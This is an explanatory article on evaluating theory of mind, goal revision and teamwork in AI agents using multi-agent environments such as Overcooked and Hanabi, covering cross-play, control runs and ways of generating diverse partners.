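# Testing theory of mind, goal revision and teamwork in AI agents with multi-agent environments

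## Agents, partners and the three abilities being tested

A multi-policy environment is a simulated world in which several agents act at the same time, each following its own decision rule. Researchers use these environments to measure how well an AI system works with partners it has never met, such as warehouse robots from another manufacturer or a person trying an assistant for the first time. This research often tests three abilities: modelling what a partner believes, revising goals when circumstances or partners require it, and teamwork. They are easy to confuse because a good teammate usually shows all three at once.

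### The formal model

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game character or a language model that can operate software. Its policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that it uses to pick the next action from what it has observed so far. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one card game or one shift in a kitchen. During an episode the environment gives out reward, a number that measures success, and the rewards add up to the return. In most tasks of interest, each agent observes only part of the world. Theory of mind is useful under this partial observation because one partner can hold a belief that the other knows to be false, which could not happen if both saw everything.

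When all the agents share one reward, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the present actions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the model as a list of nine items:

- N, the number of agents;
- S, the set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment;
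- Aⁱ, the actions open to agent i;
- P, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- Oⁱ, the observations that agent i can receive;
- Ω, the observation function, which links the state of the world to what each agent observes;
- μ₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states;
- R, the reward function, common to all the agents;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

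Agent i's policy, πⁱ, maps its local history (its own past observations and actions) to a probability for each action. The policies of all the agents form the joint policy π. The team's expected return is J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], which is the sum of discounted rewards in an episode, averaged over all the ways the episode might go. With a single agent, the model reduces to the ordinary partially observable problem. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that having several agents makes the problem harder because each agent's decisions affect all of them, but each has only local information.

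The one change this model needs for a mixed-motive task is a separate reward function for each agent. For example, fishing crews on one lake each gain from a bigger catch, but all of them lose if the stock collapses. The agents then have no single J that they all want to raise, so the tester has to decide whose return counts. Work on ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior arrangement, mostly stays closer to the shared-reward case. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) allows teammates private objectives, such as a striker's bonus for scoring, provided these do not conflict with the common task.

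### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two games are the standard tests. One is Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with what is in front of it. Most of the difficulty comes from the floor plan. Of the five original layouts, Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Forced Coordination prevents either cook from serving a dish alone. Researchers still use the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports tests on the five layouts and 100 computer-generated ones,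 as well as tests with 73 human players.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared information tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Otherwise, the team scores a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25.

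In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore also draw inferences from which hint a teammate chose. A player who hears only that one card is red may conclude that it is playable now, since the teammate would otherwise have had little reason to give that hint.

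### Why copies make misleading partners

The easiest way to test an agent is self-play, which fills every seat with copies of the agent or with the partners it trained alongside. Suppose a pair of drivers on a narrow road scores 1 for passing safely and 0 for crashing. A pair who both keep left scores 1, and so does a pair who both keep right. If the two pairs swap one driver, both new pairs score 0. Neither side of the road is better, so keeping left is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that is useful only if the partner shares it. Self-play cannot reveal that an agent relies on a convention, because all its partners share that convention.

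Cross-play seats together agents from separate training runs. Write J(π₁¹, π₂²) for the expected return when an agent from team 1 takes the first seat and an agent from team 2 the second. Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of two teams as the average over both ways of mixing them:

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

Researchers can train many teams and record the score of every pairing in a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The difference between the two averages is the self-play–cross-play gap. For the two pairs of drivers, it is 1, the largest possible value. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with many training runs, in which robots learn by self-play to swerve left or right. Each run settles on a side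 at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time when they meet.

The same kind of gap appears in Hanabi. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other.

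Chess and poker programs that learn by self-play also beat unfamiliar opponents, because in a two-player game of pure competition an opponent's mistake can only help the program. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, a program that plans for the worst case would score 3 points against the opponent's best play, and it scores 7 when the opponent blunders. In the shared-reward game, a program that plans around its partner's best reply would score 8 points with that reply, but it scores 1 when the partner errs.

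Cross-play can also mislead if all the agents were trained the same way. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play Hanabi with two bots. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but it averaged 9.15 with people. A bot trained with other-play, a method that shuffles interchangeable labels such as card colours so that no agent can rely on them, averaged 15.75 with people. The club members were not experts, which may explain part of the drop, but both bots played with the same people and the same decks. Small differences in code seem to matter less. Wolski and colleagues compared 11 implementations of other-play in a different game and found average scores of 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations, but they tested only that method and that game.

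Researchers therefore usually train the focal agent, the one under test, with one set of partners and test it with held-out partners, which are not used in training. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for such tests, uses the average return over the held-out set as the basic score. For each partner, researchers compare the agent with the best response, the policy that gets the highest return with that partner.

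No policy is the best response to every partner, so the choice of test partners also determines which behaviour counts as good. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers, in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers look alike and score 1, while the tenth scores 0.9. Partners trained by self-play will each have settled on one of the nine, so an agent meeting one for the first time can do no better than pick among the nine at random. But a partner who expects to meet strangers pulls the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, and the best response is to pull it too.

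### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute to others beliefs, goals and knowledge that may differ from one's own. Psychologists test it in children with the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" is reporting where the marble is instead of where Sally believes it is. Most children can give the correct answer, "in the basket", from about the age of four.

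Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody's belief. Suppose Sally watched through the window while Anne moved the marble, and Anne did not notice her. Sally knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket. The red hint in Hanabi also requires a second-order belief, since the player who gives it relies on how the teammate will interpret it.

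An agent can answer such questions correctly without using the answers when it acts. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is correctly predicting or reporting what is going on with another agent, from functional theory of mind, which is using that understanding to act well. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward the best response would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. In their simplest experiment, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random has an expected regret of 1 per round. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's moves with 96.8% accuracy but had a regret of 0.97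 per round, little better than random play.

Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 2, so the figure doesn't describe current systems. The distinction is still relevant, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a deeper objection to existing tests than leaked test questions.

Researchers disagree about whether acting well is enough to show theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, wants a machine to explain people's behaviour as well as predict it. Riemer and colleagues define the ability by what it achieves and do not require an explicit model of the other mind. Their own comparison program shows the weakness of that definition. It keeps a table of how much reward each move has earned, and its regret was only 0.083, yet few people would credit it with insight into minds. Low regret in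 such a simple game is evidence of adaptation. To provide evidence of belief modelling, the task has to include a partner with a false belief, and that belief has to change what the agent should do.

### Goal revision

Goal revision means changing what one pursues after a new instruction, a change in the world or new evidence about a partner. Suppose an Overcooked agent is walking towards a finished soup when its partner picks the soup up, so the agent turns round and fetches an onion. It has changed its plan, but its goal is still to deliver soup. Now suppose the agent receives a new instruction, and from then on it is rewarded only for clearing the counters. It has to change its goal, because it will get no reward for delivering soup, however well it does so.

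An agent uses theory of mind when it infers a partner's goal, for example by seeing its partner head for the dishes and concluding that the partner means to serve. It can do this without changing its own goal.

Carroll and colleagues built a planner that shows how little replanning can achieve by itself. At every step, it computed the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first action, observed the partner's move and planned again. But it never revised its assumption that the partner would behave optimally from then on, and its score fell drastically when its partner was a model of human play instead of a copy of itself.

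Mirsky and colleagues list "adapting to changes" as one of four subtasks of ad hoc teamwork, and they include new information about teammates, the environment and the task's objectives. This grouping is reasonable for a survey but too broad for a test, because if the instruction and the partner change at the same time and the score falls, the tester cannot tell which change the agent failed to adapt to.

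### Teamwork

A team's score mixes an agent's individual skill with its contribution to the team. For example, a cook working alone might deliver five soups in an episode. With a fast partner who would deliver eight alone, the pair might deliver only seven because they get in each other's way. With a slow partner who would deliver four alone but passes onions across the counter at the right moment, the pair might deliver ten. The slow partner has half the fast partner's skill but adds five soups to the cook's total instead of two.

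Carroll and colleagues suggest that the successful human–AI teams in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag may have owed their advantage to the AI's own ability rather than to teamwork. Unfamiliarity with a situation can also be mistaken for bad teamwork. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes trained agents that stall in the simplest kitchen when a human player leaves plates on several counters. They stand in a corner, or pick up and put down the same onion, although they are still able to do every step towards the next soup. An agent that had never seen plates in those places might fail in the same way with no partner present.

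Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed a way to compare two agents as teammates. The evaluator draws a competent team at random, removes one member, and records the team's score on the same task with each agent in turn filling the gap. After many repetitions, the agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool of partners and those tasks. Since everything else stays fixed, the difference in scores comes from the newcomer, apart from chance. Part of that difference is individual skill, so it helps to run each agent alone as well, where one agent can do the task.

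Each of the three abilities can occur without the others. A con artist has excellent theory of mind but is a bad teammate. A robot working alone revises its goal when it drops one errand for another on command. A team can also cooperate very well with little belief modelling. Bard and colleagues report that WTFWThat, a hand-written Hanabi program, averages 24.89 points out of 25 in five-player games when it plays every seat. Its players use a fixed code to pack information about each other's cards into their hints, and a player from outside the team would not know that code.

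### From pick-up soccer to language models

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces research on cooperation with strangers to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. In 2010 Stone and colleagues made it a formal challenge called ad hoc teamwork. One of their examples was a pick-up game of soccer between robots whose programmers had not coordinated, and the RoboCup competition later introduced a drop-in challenge for this kind of teamwork. Widely shared test suites took longer to appear. The Hanabi and Overcooked environments both date from 2019, and the Melting Pot suite brought unfamiliar partners into mixed-motive tasks from 2021. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe its second version in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

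Research on theory of mind in language models began with tests from psychology. In 2023 two groups reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief tasks. *ToMBench* (2024) recounts those reports, the contradictory findings that followed, and the suspicion that the models relied on spurious cues in the questions. Such tests give one model a written story and no partner. *The Collaboration Gap* tests language-model agents together, with no shared training or agreed protocol, and lets them adapt to each other in ordinary language. Agents that can talk freely can also propose a convention during a task, which the rules of Hanabi forbid.

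## Building a task that requires attention to the partner

Two agents that share a world, a goal and a reward can still do well while ignoring each other. Often a simple rule, such as reporting every event, earns as much reward as working out what the partner knows. Whether it does depends on what each agent sees, what one agent can do alone, the penalty for sending messages, who receives the reward and how the layouts vary. A very small task can illustrate how to check this.

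### The moved tool

A tool starts in box 1, and in half of the episodes somebody moves it to box 2. The focal agent sees everything, including whether its partner was watching. The partner opens the box where it believes the tool is. The team scores 10 points if the partner is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before the partner chooses, the focal agent may tell it where the tool is, but doing so deducts 4 points.

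Suppose the partner never sees the tool move. If the focal agent stays silent, the partner is right half the time and the team averages 5. If the agent always tells the partner where the tool is, the team averages 6. If it speaks only when the tool has moved, the team scores 10 when the tool stays put and 6 when it moves, for an average of 8. An agent that tracks the partner's belief speaks only when that belief is false. Here the belief is false exactly when the tool has moved, so this agent behaves the same way and its team also averages 8.

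The results change if the partner sees half of the moves:

| What the focal agent does | Partner sees no moves | Partner sees half the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 5 | 7.5 |
| Always tells | 6 | 6 |
| Tells after every move | 8 | 8 |
| Tracks the partner's belief | 8 | 9 |

The belief tracker now speaks in only a quarter of the episodes, so it loses an average of 1 point to messages instead of 2. Before claiming that a task tests belief modelling, a designer should compute the best score an agent can get without modelling beliefs. Here that score is 8 in both versions, and an agent can score higher only in the second.

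The designer can also adjust the margin by changing q, the fraction of moves the partner sees. Tracking beats telling after every move by 2q points and beats silence by 3(1 − q). Its margin over the better of these two rules peaks at 1.2 points, when q is 0.6, and falls to zero when the partner sees every move or none. Separately scoring the episodes in which the partner sees the move also makes the difference visible. In those episodes, tracking scores 4 points more than telling after every move, and in all others the two rules score the same.

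An agent could earn even a 9 without representing any belief. It could follow the rule "tell the partner if the tool moved while they were away", which requires attention to what the partner saw.

### What each agent sees

Only some kinds of hidden information give agents a reason to attend to each other. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) calls partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that matters to a second agent's choice, and the second agent doesn't know it and can't infer it from its own view. A fact that no agent can discover doesn't qualify, because no agent can act on it.

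Ellis and colleagues criticised SMAC, a popular test in which each agent controls one unit in a StarCraft II battle. Every battle on a given map started with the same units in the same places, so a team might win by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. To test this, they trained agents that received only the time and their own identification number. These agents won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four. The revised version, SMACv2, therefore draws new teams and starting positions for each episode.

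Agents that train together can learn to predict each other's actions without observing each other. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action, predict the others' choices, and share a reward for accuracy. Memoryless agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions averaged 9.59. Agents with neither observations nor memory averaged 9.23, because they had all settled into simple, predictable behaviour. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules, every kind of learner scored below 5.

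They then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point in each episode. Agents with memory learned to watch the partners and work out where the partners were in the cycle, while blind agents failed. The learning method was the same, so the earlier shortcut came from the task. That shortcut fails when a partner's behaviour varies in a way that agents can only discover by watching.

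### Whether one agent can finish alone

If one cook can do every job in the kitchen, two cooks may get a good team score without ever helping each other. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted useful handovers to measure how much the cooks helped each other. For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter, the other picks it up, and the onion ends up in a soup that the team delivers. Passing an object back and forth does not count.

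In one study, people played with trained agents in two of the original Overcooked layouts. The correlation between reward and useful handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, which needs both players, and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where one player can do everything. The study also paired four trained agents in Counter Circuit with a scripted partner that kept leaving onions on the shared counter. The agents ignored between 76% and 100% of these offers, yet two of the four teams still delivered soup.

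Requiring both agents also has drawbacks. Walls can fix the division of labour so firmly that each agent only has to repeat its own half of the job, whoever its partner is. A very weak partner can also hold the score at zero whatever the focal agent does, so the score can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. A useful compromise is a task that one agent can finish slowly and that two can finish much faster only if they respond to each other. The tester then has to report the solo score as well.

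### Communication and its price

When messages are unlimited and carry no penalty, an agent can tell its partner everything without considering what the partner already knows. In the box task, always telling the partner would then average 10 points, and tracking the partner's beliefs could not improve on that. If each message carried a penalty of 10 points or more, staying silent would be at least as good as sending one. Knowing when the partner needs help therefore improves the score only if the penalty is between 0 and 10 points.

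A designer can limit who hears a message instead of penalizing agents for sending it. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a grid world where each agent starts with some pieces of information and earns reward for hearing new ones and for passing on ones that are new to others. An agent can share one piece per turn, and only nearby agents hear it. But every agent can see the whole grid, so an agent may see two others meet without hearing what they exchange, and then has to estimate what each of them now knows.

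Sclar and colleagues also had to block an easy solution in which all the agents gather in one spot and share everything they know once. They gave each agent a recharge base that gives it a large reward for arriving with all the information, then erases what it has learned from others. This keeps the agents searching, and an agent's beliefs about what the others know can become outdated.

Limits can also be too tight. An agent that gets no evidence about what its partner saw or heard can only guess, so its score depends on luck and how common each case is. In the box task, the focal agent has to be able to see whether the partner was watching.

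*OvercookedV2* distinguishes arbitrary communication, whose signals mean nothing until the agents agree on a code, from grounded communication, which gives the receiver reliable information regardless of the sender's intent. An arbitrary code is therefore a convention, and agents trained by self-play will tend to adopt it whenever it reduces their reward less than grounded communication does.

### Shared and separate rewards

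A shared reward gives no agent a motive to mislead its partner or hold back help, so a failure to cooperate is more likely to come from a lack of skill. But it also rewards an idle agent for its partner's work. Separate rewards remove that benefit and make agents consider what the others want. In the Clean Up game, for instance, agents earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river.

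Clean Up is part of the original Melting Pot suite, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) present in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. When each agent has its own reward, an agent can score highly by exploiting the others. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how the partners' returns change when the tested agents join them.

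The reward used in training can differ from the one used to score the test. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. Biswas and colleagues added a training bonus for useful handovers, and in preliminary experiments handovers increased while task reward stayed about the same. But if an agent has been rewarded for handovers, the number it makes is no longer independent evidence that it cooperates.

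### How layouts vary

An agent that always plays in the same kitchen can memorise a route and a timetable. New layouts force it to respond to what it finds, but they test navigation as well as teamwork. If the kitchen and the partner both change, a low score could be due to trouble adapting to the new kitchen, the new partner or both.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tests for unfamiliar teammates in familiar layouts and for unfamiliar layouts. It evaluates two methods that learn from the record of recent play without retraining. Both methods often scored below random play in both tests, and neither clearly improved as the episodes went on. This is strong evidence against those two methods, but a test can't show which candidate is the better teammate when all of them do worse than random play.

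Random generation can also undo the designer's other choices. A generated kitchen may let a single cook do everything or put all the information in plain view. The checks on solo play and shared information therefore have to cover each layout, or at least a large sample.

### Why Overcooked needed a second version

*OvercookedV2* argues that when agents from separate training runs fail together in the original Overcooked, it is often because the partner's habits lead to situations that the agent never saw in training. Researchers tend to blame such failures on incompatible conventions.

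In a toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. He does not need to agree with Alice on which button to use, because the odd-even rule works whichever button she presses. Bobs trained by self-play still failed with new Alices, because each had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all the new Alices.

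The researchers then ran the equivalent experiment in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by self-play. They also trained ten more whose episodes started from situations collected when the agents in that group played with each other. The second group still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not learn a common convention by playing together. The table gives the average points per episode:

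| Layout | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap from self-play, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 → 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 → 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 → 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 → 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 → 44 |

Two of the five layouts had almost no gap to explain. In Forced Coordination, varied starts removed nearly all of the gap. In the other two layouts, cross-play scores more than doubled but large gaps remained, so unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure there, but not all of it. The experiment also has the usual weakness of cross-play between agents trained in the same way.

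The redesigned game gives the cooks something they need to tell each other. Each cook sees only the area around it. The game draws a recipe at random, and only a cook near the recipe indicator can read it. Starting positions can vary, and the designer can subtract points for serving the wrong dish, which discourages guessing. There are three new kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

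- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can see the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but pressing it costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button. The cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, and they have to use that feedback to work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, they get neither. One cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredient that the other puts in the pot.

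Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged between 145 and 195 in these kitchens with their own partners, but between −81 and 40 with partners they had not trained with. Varied starts no longer solved the problem, and cross-play scores stayed negative in four of the six layouts. The exception was the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar situations still account for part of the difficulty there.

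An independent audit supports one part of the redesign. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent's observations and history help predict its teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own history predicts. This information helped in one of five original layouts and in nine of eleven layouts in the new version. But agents with memory did no better than memoryless ones in any of the eleven new layouts. The audit tested agents with the same partners they had trained with, so they could have developed a shared code during training. In cross-play, an agent has to remember what an unfamiliar partner did earlier, so memory may matter more there than these results suggest.

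No method did well with unfamiliar partners in the new kitchens until November 2026, when Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues published *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave language models two hours to write a program that plays the game, and the models could test it only against copies of itself. When programs that Claude Fable 5.1 had written in separate runs were paired, their average scores ranged from 130 to 218 across the six layouts. In the simple protocol-formation kitchen, these programs scored 172, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 6.

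Memorised solutions probably do not explain this. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods. The models also did well in two newly designed kitchens. They may still coordinate more easily with each other than with a person, because they learned from much of the same text. The result shows that strangers can succeed in these kitchens, so the earlier scores were low because of the methods, not because the task was impossible.

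### Control runs

Most tasks are too complicated to solve by hand like the box task. The designer has to estimate the same quantities by running agents whose limits or advantages are known:

- One agent alone, with the partner removed or standing still. If the score barely drops, the task does not require a partner.
- All information shared, so that every agent knows what the others know. If the agents still fail, the obstacle is something like navigation or planning, and the task cannot isolate belief modelling.
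- A scripted team known to succeed, working under the same limits as the tested agents. This shows that the task is possible in the time allowed and gives a realistic target.
- The best available policy that ignores the partner. This includes simple rules, blind agents and memoryless agents.

A designer can use the run with shared information to screen tasks. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, reject any household task that agents fail with every secret revealed. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also require that agents usually fail when they can't share information. In their tasks, a group chooses between options, and each member holds a different piece of the evidence. A generated task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts,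 and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts and no discussion. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed. Which tasks pass depends on the model used, so a designer should repeat the check when stronger models arrive.

Requiring agents to share information can also show why a group fails. On 18 of these tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents that discussed the problem freely were right 3.7% of the time. When the researchers made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. The agents could combine the facts but had not shared them in free discussion.

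A scripted team is useful because even fully informed agents may learn badly. Sclar and colleagues compared their agents with an "oracle" that always knew what everyone else knew. They warn that even the oracle may not find a good strategy in larger worlds, so they also scripted a simple team whose members meet in the middle of the grid, take turns sharing information and then return to the recharge bases. Researchers can also use scripts to show that a task is still possible after a disruption, as Kim, Agichtein and colleagues did in *When the Plan Changes* (2026) for teams whose objectives change partway through.

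The run that ignores the partner is the hardest to get right. If an agent trained without seeing its partner succeeds, the task has a shortcut, but failure doesn't rule one out, because a better learner might find it. Several simple hand-written rules that ignore the partner are therefore worth testing too.

In the box task with a partner who sees half the moves, an agent that does nothing earns 7.5, the best rule that ignores the partner earns 8, and a scripted belief tracker earns 9. The team would earn 10 if the partner saw every move, but 10 is an unfair target because telling the partner about a missed move lowers the team's score. An agent that averages 8.5 has achieved half the gain available from attending to the partner, which is the difference between 8 and 9, although its raw score is 85% of the maximum.

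## Assembling the partners an agent will meet

The box task can distinguish an agent that tracks beliefs from one that speaks after every move only if the partner sees some of the moves. A partner pool, the set of policies from which a tester draws partners, therefore needs partners that call for different behaviour. Most of them also need to be competent, because all candidates look equally bad with a partner that nobody could work with.

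### Hand-written partners

The oldest way to create partners is to write rules for how they act. *JaxAHT* has an Overcooked partner that only handles onions and another that specialises in plates. It also has partners for Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which some food is too heavy for one agent to collect. One, called Entitled, waits until its teammate is standing next to the food before it approaches.

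Rules are easy to inspect, and a tester can write one to make a specific demand on the focal agent. But writing such rules takes expert knowledge of how teammates are likely to behave, which is often missing or hard to put into words (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022, *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*).

In *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the tester writes rewards instead. The tester lists events, such as putting an onion in a pot, and each partner trains with a bonus or penalty for a few of them. The partner still earns the ordinary game reward, which discourages it from ruining the task. Because partners that look different may all call for the same response, the toolkit then selects partners for which the best responses differ as much as possible. Writing rewards takes less work than writing rules, but it can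 only produce habits that the list of events can describe.

### Separate training runs and their checkpoints

Repeated self-play is an easier source of partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, varying only the random seed, and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. The different seeds produce different conventions, and the earlier checkpoints provide less skilled partners without extra training. A new agent then trained with all 96 saved policies, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

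The researchers also trained agents with the final checkpoints only, and with final checkpoints of partners whose networks varied in size and memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode:

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Final checkpoints only | Final only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Agents from other self-play runs | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
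| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving the weaker partners, which were earlier checkpoints, out of the pool more than halved the agent's score when it was paired with a model of human play. Using partners with varied networks recovered part of the loss, but it did not improve the score when the pool already included the earlier checkpoints.

However, more seeds don't guarantee more strategies. In the lever game from Treutlein and colleagues, a thousand self-play runs would cover the nine 1-point levers very well, but there might still be no agent that pulls the 0.9 lever.

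### Partners trained to be incompatible

Researchers can also reward partners for being different from each other, but many differences don't matter to a teammate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two Overcooked teams that divide the work the same way and differ only in the routes they walk, so their members could swap teams without any loss. Rahman and colleagues call a difference superficial if the same best response works with both partners.

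Their method, BRDiv, measures diversity by returns. It trains several partners together with a best response to each. Write Cᵢⱼ for the expected return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. The method maximises

BRDiv = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)

where the double sums run over all pairs of different partners. The Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ term is large when each partner does well with its own best response, which keeps out useless partners. The Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ terms are large when partner i does badly with responses meant for others. The Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ terms are large when the response to partner i does badly with other partners.

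Suppose two players score 1 if they meet at the same landmark and 0 otherwise. One partner always goes to landmark A and another always goes to B. Each scores 1 with its own best response and 0 with the other's, so the formula gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If both partners go to A by different routes, each scores 1 with either best response, so the formula gives only 2.

### How incompatibility turns into sabotage

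Two partners could also get a high total while both going to A, if each first made a private signal and then refused to move unless the teammate gave the right answer. If the signal takes a little time, each might score 0.95 with its own best response and 0 with the other's. The formula then gives 5.7, almost as much as for two partners with different destinations. If the method has to produce a third partner when there are only two landmarks, this kind of sabotage may be the easiest way to raise the total.

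Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In their Overcooked example, a cook leaves a plate in an odd place and sabotages the game unless its partner picks the plate up. The self-play score hardly drops, because the cook's usual partner always picks it up. An agent that trains with such cooks learns little about cooperation and is unlikely to meet one in practice.

CoMeDi trains partners one after another. Each new partner is rewarded for a high score in self-play and penalized for a high score with the most compatible earlier partner. To discourage handshakes, the method adds mixed play. An episode starts with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switches without notice to self-play, and the partner is rewarded for its score after the switch. A partner that gives up after a failed handshake therefore loses points with its own team.

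One test of mixed play used a game where two agents move along a line of five spots and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player stepped off in 16% of the cross-play games. With a mixed-play weight of 0.25, this never happened, but the new partner still played imperfectly with its own copy. At a weight of 0.5, it played perfectly with its copy. At a weight of 1, the new partner behaved exactly like the old one in 24% of games, which removed much of the diversity. The right weight probably differs between games, and a designer has to find it by trial.

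Mixed play hides from a partner whether it is playing with a stranger. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that this can't be a complete solution. In its example, a game with a single observation leaves nothing to hide, yet CoMeDi would still pick needlessly incompatible actions. The paper's alternative accepts lower cross-play scores only where doing so improves self-play. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures the problem by putting a boundary around a simple meeting task and counting how often agents leave the area when paired with strangers. CoMeDi's partners left more often than those from the paper's own method.

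### Partners aimed at the learner's weaknesses

A pool of partners made in advance may be easy for one agent and impossible for another. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead generates partners in response to the agent being trained. It trains a partner to maximise the current agent's regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best response to that partner. It then adds this partner to the pool, trains the agent with partners drawn at random from the whole pool, and repeats the process.

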